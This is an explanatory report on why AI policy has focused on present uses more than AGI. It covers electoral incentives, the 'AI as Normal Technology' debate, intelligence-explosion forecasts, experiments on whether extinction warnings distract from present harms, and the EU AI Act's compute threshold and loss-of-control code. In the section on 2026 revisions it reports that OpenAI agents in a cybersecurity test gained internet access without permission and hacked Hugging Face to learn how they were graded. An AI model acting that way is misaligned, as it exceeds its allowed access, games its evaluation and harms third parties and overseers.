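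Disagreement about what AGI means is a weaker explanation. Lawmakers have used compute thresholds to write rules for powerful models without defining AGI, and governments have passed many laws about AI even though people disagree about how to define that too. Some definitions of AGI would certainly be useless in a statute, though. According to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI as AI that can create $100 billion in profits. *AGI Hype*, an online essay, says OpenAI has loosened its own definition, from systems that outperform humans to systems that perform at levels "comparable to humans".

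A shortage of technical staff could also lead officials to focus on familiar uses of AI. If so, officials who know more about AI should pay more attention to its most advanced forms. The national security practitioners, who mostly dealt with AI at work and expected AGI soon, loosely fit this pattern. But a government that worries about AGI is more likely to hire people who understand it, so cause and effect are hard to separate. Expertise doesn't always lead to concern about AGI, either, since many academics who study AI doubt that current methods will produce it.

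The wish for economic growth is too common to explain why some governments write rules for frontier models and others don't. Poorer countries would be expected to put development ahead of safety because they want to catch up economically, and the African strategies that Iluobe and Selvan studied do so. But rich countries have similar priorities. Canada's most ambitious target is for business adoption, and most national strategies worldwide aim at leadership in AI. A simpler explanation may be that most countries have no company that builds frontier models, and so have no one to impose such rules on.

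### Four years against a 1% chance

Elections give officials a reason to prefer visible problems, even when less visible ones are expected to do more damage. Suppose one harm does 1,000 units of damage to society every year, while a disaster that would do 1,000,000 units has a 1% chance of happening in any given year. The disaster's expected damage is 10,000 units a year, ten times that of the certain harm.

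An official who serves for four years will see the certain harm every year, but has only about a 4% chance (1 − 0.99⁴) of seeing the disaster, which has a 1% chance of happening each year. An official who ignores the disaster will therefore probably leave office before it happens. A young voter with 50 years left to live has about a 40% chance of seeing it happen.

Success in making a disaster less likely is just as hard to see. A policy that halves the certain harm prevents 500 units a year, and the people it helps may be grateful. Lowering the disaster's yearly chance from 1% to 0.95% prevents the same amount on average, but nobody could detect the improvement in four years without a disaster.

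Officials don't know the true chance of catastrophe, which the example sets at 1%. If it is 0.1%, the two harms have the same expected loss, and if it is 0.01%, the expected loss from the certain harm is ten times larger. Estimates of AI catastrophe differ by more than that, partly because forecasters define catastrophe differently. The example also assumes that money spent on either harm would work equally well, but a government may know how to reduce lending discrimination and not know how to control a machine more capable than its own staff. Finally, the example treats a loss of 1,000,000 units as a thousand times worse than a loss of 1,000. Many people would count extinction as worse than that, since nobody would be left to recover from it.

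Some officials do care what happens after they leave office. If elections are why others don't, politicians who never face voters should say more about distant disasters. The two debates on advanced AI in the unelected House of Lords fit this explanation, but ControlAI helped some of the speakers, which could also explain the debates. The explanation also works only while the danger seems distant. The experts in the MIT survey put the chance of several kinds of AI catastrophe above 10% by 2030, and an official who believed them would have ordinary career reasons to act.

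### Too early to know, too late to change

Waiting for better evidence makes sense if a government can act just as easily later. David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that it often can't. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes the core of his argument: "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is obvious, he argued, change has become slow and expensive.

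In 2021, a government could have set conditions for general-purpose chatbots with little disruption, because few people used them and few businesses depended on them. But it would not have known which conditions to set. By the time parents and teachers could see the effects, companies had built products around chatbots and millions of people relied on them.

*Ethics Readiness of Technology* (2025) describes a knowledge problem early in a technology's development, when its effects are hard to foresee, and a power problem later, when the technology is hard to change. Carvão and colleagues add a "pacing problem", in which legal institutions can't keep up with technical change, so a government will probably respond late even to a harm it has seen. These problems would lead governments to concentrate on uses whose effects they already know. Most governments have done roughly that, but the explanations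 based on ministries and elections predict the same thing.

Collingridge did not think the dilemma was hopeless. A common remedy is to keep a technology flexible, so that people can correct mistakes as they find them. This works for hiring software, which a regulator can order a company to change or withdraw, but it works less well for AGI if the danger is loss of control, because people could then no longer make corrections. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) makes the related point that early action on limited information might prevent a harm that spreads quickly through complex systems, while later action on full information might no longer work.

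Taken to its extreme, this argument would justify restricting any technology that someone can imagine causing a disaster. How well it applies to AI depends on how much time would pass between the first clear signs of danger and the point when it is too late to correct the problem.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

The best-known case for concentrating on how people use AI is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They call AI "normal" because they think people can keep control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs, and because they expect its effects to arrive over decades. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word does not mean minor.

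Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to arrive slowly because they depend on three stages, each with its own limits on speed. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model, companies turn it into products, and people and organisations decide whether to adopt them. A hospital that buys a diagnostic system, however capable, still has to change how its staff work and satisfy its regulators. Most of AI's effects would therefore appear where people use it, which is where application-focused policy applies. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology, because the likely harms would then resemble those of earlier technologies, such as inequality.

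Slow adoption gives little protection against misuse, because criminals don't have to wait for institutions such as hospitals to reorganise. To deal with misuse, Narayanan and Kapoor rely on resilience, the capacity of a society to withstand and recover from harm. Their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, compares resilience with nonproliferation, which tries to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading. Nuclear nonproliferation works, to a degree, because bombs need enriched uranium. AI has no equivalent, and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best private ones. Restrictions would briefly delay the spread and then fail all at once. Resilience would mean, for example, screening orders for synthetic DNA more carefully or helping schools and power companies find flaws in their software.

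If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, governments are working on the right kind of problem but may be doing it badly. The two researchers call policy on resilience "underwhelming". Resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, and they think decades of added procedures and veto points have left the US federal government bad at providing these. Restricting a few AI companies is easier, since a president can do it without Congress. This explanation differs from the usual one about slow institutions because it implies that a weak government might neglect advanced AI for years and then impose a sudden, severe restriction.

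The journalist Derek Thompson called the 2025 essay one of the best pieces of writing on AI and agreed that AI's effects on jobs had been slow, but he asked, "what if it's wrong?" Models acquire dangerous skills that their developers did not expect, and Thompson thought this could justify stopping companies from selling some models.

### Research that needs no customers

The strongest reply to the argument about slow adoption is that an AI company can use its own systems to build better ones without selling them. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) makes this case. Its co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They use "intelligence explosion" to mean AI compressing years of AI progress into months or less.

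Automation of AI development is already well under way. Anthropic reports that AI wrote a few per cent of its approved code in January 2025 and more than 80% by May 2026. It also reports that the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI matches expert researchers, a single leading company could run the equivalent of millions of them if running costs are similar to today's, compared with the thousands that leading companies now employ.

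More researchers don't guarantee faster progress, because discoveries get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Chan and colleagues describe the balance with a number, r, which compares the growth of the automated workforce with the growing difficulty of research:

- If r is below 1, progress slows down.
- If r is exactly 1, progress continues at the same rate.
- If r is above 1, progress accelerates.

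An earlier study of three areas of AI research estimated r at between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed in that range after AI took over all the research, and nothing else slowed progress, advances would come at ten times today's pace within about 18 months.

Computing power could also easily limit how fast AI improves, because researchers need it to run experiments. If useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest models, the limited evidence suggests that better software alone can't cause an explosion. Training a leading model can also take three months or more, however clever its designers are. Chan and colleagues describe the evidence on computing power as mixed and the data behind r as limited. They add that even superhuman AI might not transform the wider economy quickly, because laboratories and supply chains take time. AI could therefore advance very fast inside a few companies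 while hospitals and factories change as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues (2026), in *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change*, rejected the argument in November. They say Chan and colleagues predicted that AI research will be fully automatic by 2028, which overstates the forecast. Chan and colleagues used "tentative extrapolations" to forecast that AI will be able to complete months-long research projects by mid-2028, and said that full automation within a few years deserves serious attention.

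Hattiangadi and colleagues make a stronger argument when they say that progress might need a conceptual breakthrough that nobody has made. But their argument that there is little reason to expect machines to work out how to build AGI, since people don't know how, is weak. Researchers regularly finish projects that they did not know how to complete when they began, and AI already does a growing share of such work.

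Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring standard reports on how far companies have automated their research, and letting independent evaluators test systems before companies use them internally. A rule about hiring or health care would not cover a model used only inside the company that built it. Better technical staff in government would not solve this problem either, because the companies hold most of the information.

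### What each side revised in 2026

The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. In a July lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said the normal-technology framework holds "unless and until" there is a break with the past, such as AI that improves itself. Chan and colleagues argue that this break may be close.

Events that summer led to a larger revision. OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test gained internet access without permission and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to find out how the test was graded. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) admitted that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also admitted that they had underestimated how fast AI could improve at hacking and paid too little attention to dangers that arise before a model is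 released. A policy that covers only the use of finished products would also miss those dangers.

Kapoor and Narayanan kept the rest of the framework. The agents' misbehaviour became public while they were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at concealing what they had done, which fits the expectation of gradual change and early warnings. Kapoor and Narayanan want companies to be liable for what their agents do and more research on controlling agents.

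Kokotajlo and Lifland of AI Futures changed their minds more than once. In 2025 they and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own research during 2027 and quickly becomes superhuman. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised this to about 75%. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028.

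The biggest change came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they now expected an AI able to replace all of a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slowed development. Their main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past (with a wide range, from 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up from AI by November. The surprise is a reason to take rapid automation more seriously, but also to be cautious about the new dates, which the same forecasters produced in a hurry.

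### Whether AGI talk protects present products

Critics of the industry say its claims about AGI serve its own interests. The AI Now Institute argues that constant promises of AGI make the present course of AI look inevitable and attract investment to the largest companies. It says these promises also give governments "an excuse to sit on their hands" while existing systems affect people's lives. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) says technology leaders present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe. After the warnings of September 2026, Sinha (2026) wrote in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* that such language misdirects public concern and derails legal responses.

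*AGI Hype* argues that a company that cares only about profit should want governments to concentrate on AGI. If AGI arrives, the consequences for today's companies are unclear whatever laws are in place. If it never arrives, rules on present uses would limit their power, while rules aimed at AGI would leave them free to sell ordinary AI with few restrictions.

This reasoning assumes that attention to AGI takes attention away from present harms, an assumption that experiments could test. It also predicts that companies will welcome laws aimed at the most powerful models, but many have not. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safeguards against catastrophes from the largest models. IBM's witness had already asked the Senate to regulate specific uses of AI and not the technology itself, which is the opposite of what *AGI Hype* predicts.

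The AI Now Institute's version fits this record better, because a company that wants no binding rules would oppose both kinds. According to Time magazine, OpenAI urged European officials in 2022 not to treat its general-purpose systems as high-risk. Its leaders signed the public statement on extinction the following year. But AI companies have not all taken the same position. Anthropic supported a later and lighter California law on frontier models, and Amodei has called on companies to "pace the frontier", or slow down. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft joined Chan and colleagues in asking governments to consider reporting duties that would fall most heavily on companies like their employers. Their signatures don't commit those employers to anything, though, and a leading company might also welcome a slowdown that preserved its lead.

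Some employees have risked or accepted personal losses to give their warnings. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he risked losing shares that made up most of his family's wealth by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI later said it would not take the shares back. Jacob Coxon gave up a job at Anthropic in September 2026. People who only wanted to raise the value of their company's shares would be unlikely to do this. These choices are good evidence that some of the fear inside these companies is sincere, but weaker evidence that executives are sincere, because executives have kept their jobs and shares.

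People's motives for making a prediction don't determine whether it is correct. A commenter on *AGI Hype* objected that learning that predictions of AGI serve as advertising doesn't change how likely AGI is. The essay concedes that nobody can prove what company leaders intend. The other side faces similar suspicion. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, suggests that their essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true.

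## Experiments on whether AGI warnings displace concern about present harms

The complaint that talk of AGI gives governments an excuse to neglect existing problems depends on the factual claim that attention to future AI reduces attention to what AI does now. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, call this the Distraction Argument. *Nature*'s editors made the argument in June 2023, when they told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". They concluded that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" (quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial).

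The people who make this argument have little else in common. Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher and industry critic, has described warnings about extinction as a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI companies. But Nick Clegg made a similar argument when he ran global affairs at Meta, which builds frontier models and has its own reasons to keep regulators' attention elsewhere. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee said that apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. The argument returned with the warnings of September 2026. The AI critic Gary Marcus (2026) wrote in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that constant focus on the end of the world "has made the situation worse". The science writer Philip Ball (2026) made the same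 complaint in the title of *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*.

"Distraction" can mean several things, which need different evidence:

- Public concern: people who hear about extinction worry less about bias, fraud or jobs.
- Legislators' time: hearings and bills about advanced AI take the place of hearings and bills about present harms.
- Research money: funders pay for work on extreme risks with money that would otherwise have gone to work on existing systems.

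Researchers can test the claim about public concern with an ordinary survey experiment. Legislatures and funders are much harder to study because researchers can't randomly assign which ones hear warnings about extinction.

### Five headlines and 10,800 people

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim about public concern in three online experiments. They recruited different participants for each experiment through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, that May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

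Each experiment had four groups. One read five headlines about existential threats from AI, with short introductory texts. Another read about immediate harms, a third read about AI's benefits, and the control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in tone or political slant would not affect the answers.

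Participants then rated statements about existential risks, immediate harms and benefits. The project measured 19 outcomes, but the article concentrates on three. "Capability" measured how likely participants thought AI was to cause a problem or be capable of causing it. "Likelihood" measured whether they thought the problem would occur within ten years, and "impact" measured how significant they thought it would be if it did. The first experiment used only the capability question. Hoes and Gilardi later suspected that this question mixed up likelihood and impact, so they asked about those two separately in the second experiment and used all three questions in the third.

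This is how the existential headlines changed the ratings:

| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| Capability to cause existential harm | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Capability to cause existential harm | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
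| Capability to cause immediate harm | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the chance of seeing an effect at least this large if the headlines made no difference, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. The adjustment allows for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many, three or four would be expected to pass that threshold by luck alone.

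The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing an existential disaster, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. Six of the seven ratings for immediate harms also rose, although only one of these increases was still significant after the adjustment. If the headlines had distracted people from immediate harms, those ratings should have fallen.

The exception was the drop of 0.42 points in the perceived impact of immediate harms, which only just missed the threshold. This drop is the study's best evidence for distraction, but the third experiment found a slight rise instead. That experiment was larger, and its participants rated every statement, whereas those in the second rated one of each kind. The unadjusted p-value for the rise, 0.45, implies that a true drop of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale is unlikely. This is less certain for Britain,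 because half the participants in the second experiment were British and everyone in the third was American.

Participants also continued to rate immediate harms as more likely than existential ones and more within AI's capabilities, and they rated the impact of the two about equally. In the University of Zurich's announcement, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi said that respondents were "much more worried" about present risks. The ratings don't quite show that. Biased software and misinformation already exist, so even people who are very worried about extinction should rate them as more likely than extinction over the next ten years. The equal ratings for impact are stranger, since extinction would be worse than almost any amount of misinformation. Perhaps participants did not take the scenario entirely seriously, or perhaps a scale that stops at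 10 leaves too little room to separate a serious problem from the end of humanity.

### What one sitting can't show

Hearing about extinction every day for weeks, as many Americans did in September 2026, may have larger effects than reading five headlines once. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of a talk and discussion at Harvard University. Their median estimate of the existential risk from advanced AI developed unimpeded rose from 50% to 70%, with the largest changes among people who knew least about the subject beforehand. The audience had chosen to attend, so they were probably more open to the argument than most people. The survey results are about existential risk, so they can't show whether worry about bias or jobs fell.

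Warnings may also have become more believable since 2024. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups that Engagious, a firm that tests political messages, held in July and August 2026. Participants turned a dial to show how they felt about a script as they listened to it. In July, liberals found the script's warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For August, the firm replaced the executives' warnings with the story of the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the incident, many were horrified, and catastrophic risk no longer seemed like scaremongering to them.

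The groups were small, and the firm changed other parts of the script between rounds, so the incident may not explain all of the change. But if people now find such warnings more credible, the warnings might compete with present harms for public concern more strongly than they did in 2024. No published study appears to have repeated the Zurich test since the incident.

Rating scales also let people express concern about everything. A participant can give ten points to both extinction and discrimination, while a member of parliament with one question to put to a minister has to choose. Hoes and Gilardi did ask participants to rank some of the outcomes, but their article's conclusion is based on the ratings.

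News editors face a similar limit. If a newspaper replaces a story about discriminatory software with one about extinction, its readers lose the first story. Experiments that compare people who read about extinction with people who read nothing don't measure that loss. The loss has probably been small so far, since existential risk took up a minor share of the coverage of AI harms between 2022 and 2024, but it could be much larger during a surge like the one in September.

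### Which warnings make people act

Studies that force people to choose between messages more closely reflect the problem of limited attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 which messages would make them most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. The team wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

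Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the respondent picked the most and least compelling. A typical respondent therefore saw each message three or four times, in different combinations. This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from rating every message as highly compelling.

Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk had the lowest score overall and came last or second to last in most demographic groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth of the six themes. Each theme had only three messages, so the wording of one could strongly affect the theme's score. One unpopular message about a chatbot used as a therapist lowered the average for mental health. The scores are also relative, so a theme can come last even if people find it fairly persuasive.

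Trippenbach and colleagues work for the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and their stated aim is to mobilise the public. They think campaigners should build demand for AI regulation by talking about jobs and children, and their results support that strategy. But they also take the danger of extinction seriously, so they had no obvious reason to want extinction to come last in the results.

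A larger British trial gave a similar result. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology entrepreneur, reports that Social Change Lab, a group that studies protest movements, randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different AI harms in March 2026. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14. Over a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. Like Trippenbach and colleagues, the lab aimed its work at campaigners. Its funding appeal on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk experimental message testing*, promised evidence that AI safety campaigners and their funders could "use immediately".

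The essay also compares public support for two real campaigns. About 300 people attended a London protest in February 2026 by PauseAI, a group that campaigns about the risk of human extinction from AI, while a petition against one data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures. This is weaker evidence than the trial because signing a petition takes much less effort than attending a protest.

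These tests make it hard to believe that the risk of extinction easily pushes other harms out of people's minds, since it ranks lower when people compare the two directly. But they don't test for distraction, which would require asking people about jobs or bias after they had heard about extinction, as Hoes and Gilardi did.

### Whether present harms crowd out extinction

Some people who fear extinction make the opposite complaint. Eliezer Yudkowsky has objected that smaller, current problems derailed efforts to stop AI from killing everyone. If this is right, a government that concentrates on chatbots and hiring software may think it has dealt with AI.

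The main finding from Zurich does not show whether stories about bias make extinction seem less important, because that could happen even if extinction warnings leave concern about bias unchanged. But the experiments did include a group that read only about immediate harms, and participants also rated existential risks. Hoes and Gilardi have published their data, so other researchers could test for this reverse effect without a new survey.

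Most of the other evidence on public opinion suggests that the two concerns reinforce each other. The script that worked best for Engagious began with jobs, data centres, harm to children and privacy, moved on to the Hugging Face incident and only then raised catastrophe. Whether or not they worried about catastrophe, participants in the July groups also supported six proposed measures, including federal testing of AI systems and a compulsory "kill switch" for crises. People can therefore support rules aimed at the most powerful models for reasons unrelated to extinction.

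Trippenbach and colleagues found a similar pattern in Google searches. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the public letters of 2023 and the Bletchley summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press reported suicides linked to chatbots.

But a demand for regulation can lead to a law that does nothing about advanced AI. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites Britain's Online Safety Act as a hopeful precedent. The death of Molly Russell, a girl who had seen harmful content on Instagram, helped produce a law that governs online platforms much more broadly, and ministers have since extended it to AI chatbots. The law still deals with what people encounter online, however. Parents alarmed by chatbots might stop paying attention once they get age limits. No experiment has followed people long enough to find out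 whether this happens.

### Committee time and grants

The evidence on legislators and funders is mostly observational. According to Swoboda and colleagues, the Distraction Argument requires talk of existential risk to increase investment in AI, let technology executives dominate the policy debate, let companies steer that debate towards the future, or lead politicians to write bills about future systems. It also requires these effects to reduce efforts against present harms.

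Swoboda and colleagues found little support for either step. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT probably caused both the investment and the worry. For politicians, they cite California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed SB 1047, which aimed to prevent catastrophes from the largest models. The veto is poor evidence about how legislators spend their time, because they had already worked on the bill. Swoboda and colleagues also concede that some choices involve a trade-off. Someone worried about discrimination might spend a safety budget on removing biased material from training data, which someone worried about loss of control might consider useless.

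One of the seven co-authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks. Much of their evidence comes from a 2023 analysis by Grunewald, who worked in AI governance and felt closer to the people worried about extinction. Grunewald looked at legislation, Google searches, social media followers and grants to see whether interest in present harms had fallen after the risk of extinction became prominent that spring.

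Grunewald noted that President Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as more extreme dangers. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to fight discrimination by software, had warned that talk of extinction shifted money and legislators' attention, but she called the order "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress also introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and privacy that year. The Bletchley summit provided some evidence of displacement, since three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential danger. Grunewald thought this evidence was weaker because an international meeting naturally concentrates on global risks.

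To analyze searches, Grunewald used a statistical model in which general interest in AI drives searches about both extinction and other AI topics. After adjusting for that general interest, most effects of interest in extinction were too small to distinguish from zero. More interest in extinction went with somewhat fewer searches for copyright and slightly fewer for "AI ethics", but more for the Algorithmic Justice League. The model assumes that nothing else links these searches, which Grunewald admitted was untrue. It also implied that interest in extinction slightly reduced searches for Paul Christiano, a researcher known for working on that danger, so the small effects it found are not very reliable.

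Critics of present-day AI did not lose followers or grants either. In August 2023, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, compared with a 2021 grant of $570,000 over five years. That November, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on current harms. But grants take months to arrange, so some of these may have been under way before the extinction statement of May 2023. Groups whose funding rose might also have received more if nobody had talked about extinction.

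Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, once believed that AGI warnings distract from present harms, but he publicly admitted in 2025 that he had been wrong. He thought neither individual opinion nor policy had gone the way the argument predicted. In his view, campaigners on present harms and on extreme risks had often benefited from each other's efforts since the Biden order, even though they were generally unwilling to cooperate. His change of mind reflects considered judgement, but nobody has measured the effect on policy.

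The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (September 2026) still treats the question as contested. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented social and environmental harms less visible. It counts the Zurich experiments as evidence against a simple effect on individuals, but leaves open the effect on institutions' agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention.

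The claims about legislators' time and research money therefore have not been strictly tested. A researcher could start by checking whether the share of documents mentioning discrimination fell after spring 2023 in AGORA, the archive behind the count of federal documents. A fall would be hard to interpret, because officials were also dealing with general-purpose chatbots by then, and a new president with different priorities took office in January 2025. Committee calendars and individual funders' budgets would provide more direct evidence, since hearing time or grant money spent on one subject can't be spent on another.

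## How laws came to cover both uses and powerful models

The European Union's AI Act, the broadest AI law so far, began as a law about uses of AI, such as hiring, credit and policing. Legislators later added duties for the companies that build powerful models and kept the rules on uses. The Act therefore does not fit the claim that attention to AGI pushed present harms off legislators' agendas.

### From uses to models in the EU AI Act

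The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Its draft sorted AI systems by use. It banned a few practices, such as social scoring by governments, and set strict requirements for "high-risk" uses, including hiring, credit scoring, education and policing. Companies would have to tell people when they were talking to a chatbot, and most other AI systems would face no new requirements. The draft had no category for models that could do many tasks, so its rules would apply to such a model only once someone put it to a particular use.

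National governments started to fill this gap in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. The Future of Life Institute had been lobbying for rules on general-purpose AI since 2021, while OpenAI lobbied against treating its general-purpose systems as high-risk. The version of the law that ministers agreed on in December 2022 covered general-purpose AI, but mainly where it might be put to a high-risk use.

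In April 2023, about a dozen members of the European Parliament who were working on the AI Act replied to a public letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. They disagreed with some of the letter's more alarmist statements but agreed that very powerful AI needed urgent political attention. In June, the Parliament proposed duties for anyone who builds a general-purpose model, regardless of how customers use it. At the end of 2023, negotiators added stricter duties for the most capable models, over the objections of France, Germany and Italy, which preferred codes of conduct to binding rules.

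The final Act does not use the term AGI, but its preamble mentions models that copy themselves or train other models, and problems of control that arise when a model does not follow human intent. Those phrases come from AGI discussion. It is less clear how much the warnings of 2023 contributed to the Act's duties. ChatGPT's popularity would probably have led legislators to write rules for general-purpose models anyway, though not necessarily a special tier for the most powerful ones.

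### What 10²⁵ operations means

The stricter tier applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the risk of serious effects on health, safety, rights or society across the EU. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this tier if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. By this estimate, a model with 500 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens takes about 10²⁵ operations to train. If one chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 10,000 chips would need 29 days to train it. The American state laws set their threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶, the same figure as in President Biden's 2023 executive order. The same chips would need about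 290 days to reach it.

Compute appeals to lawmakers because a company can calculate it before training starts, whereas nobody knows exactly what a model can do until it exists. But compute becomes a worse proxy for ability as training methods improve. Suppose researchers halve the compute needed for a given level of ability every year. If a model takes 10²⁶ operations to train in 2025, an equally able one would take 1.25 × 10²⁵ in 2028, far below the American threshold and only just above the European one.

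The EU left itself some ways to correct for this. The Commission can move a model that falls below the threshold into the stricter tier because of its abilities or number of users, and it can change the threshold. A company whose model exceeds the threshold can also argue that it does not belong in that tier. The American states have much less flexibility, since their legislatures would have to amend the law.

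### Loss of control in the code of practice

The Act requires companies to assess and reduce systemic risks but leaves most of the method to a code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Yoshua Bengio, who later co-wrote the paper by Chan and colleagues on an intelligence explosion, helped lead the work on the code's safety chapter.

That chapter lists four risks that a company has to examine for every model in the stricter tier. Three are cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The fourth is loss of control, which the code defines as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The code lists deception, self-replication, resistance to having goals changed, and AI that improves other AI among its possible sources. This is probably as close as binding law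 anywhere has come to addressing the central worry of AGI discussion, although the code is voluntary.

A company that signs has to test its model for these risks, decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable, and add safeguards if the model exceeds that level. If the risk is still unacceptable, the company must not release the model. Letting each company propose its own acceptable level weakens these requirements. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can challenge a lenient level, but it has no agreed number to hold the company to and no agreed test for loss of control.

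Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the code's signatories. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code's measures "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*. A company that refuses still has to meet its duties under the Act and show in some other way that it does.

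### The rules on uses fall behind

The duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the AI Office could enforce them from 2 August 2026. According to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, officials can demand documents, get access to models for testing, order a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission had spent the year before enforcement began in technical talks with companies about how they assess systemic risks.

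The strict duties for high-risk uses, which were the core of the 2021 proposal, were due on the same day. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* records, six days before the deadline. The position on 5 December 2026 was this:

| Duty | Trigger | Status |
|---|---|---|
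| Bans on practices such as social scoring | Use | In force since February 2025 |
| Duties for general-purpose models, including the stricter tier | Type and power of model | In force since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
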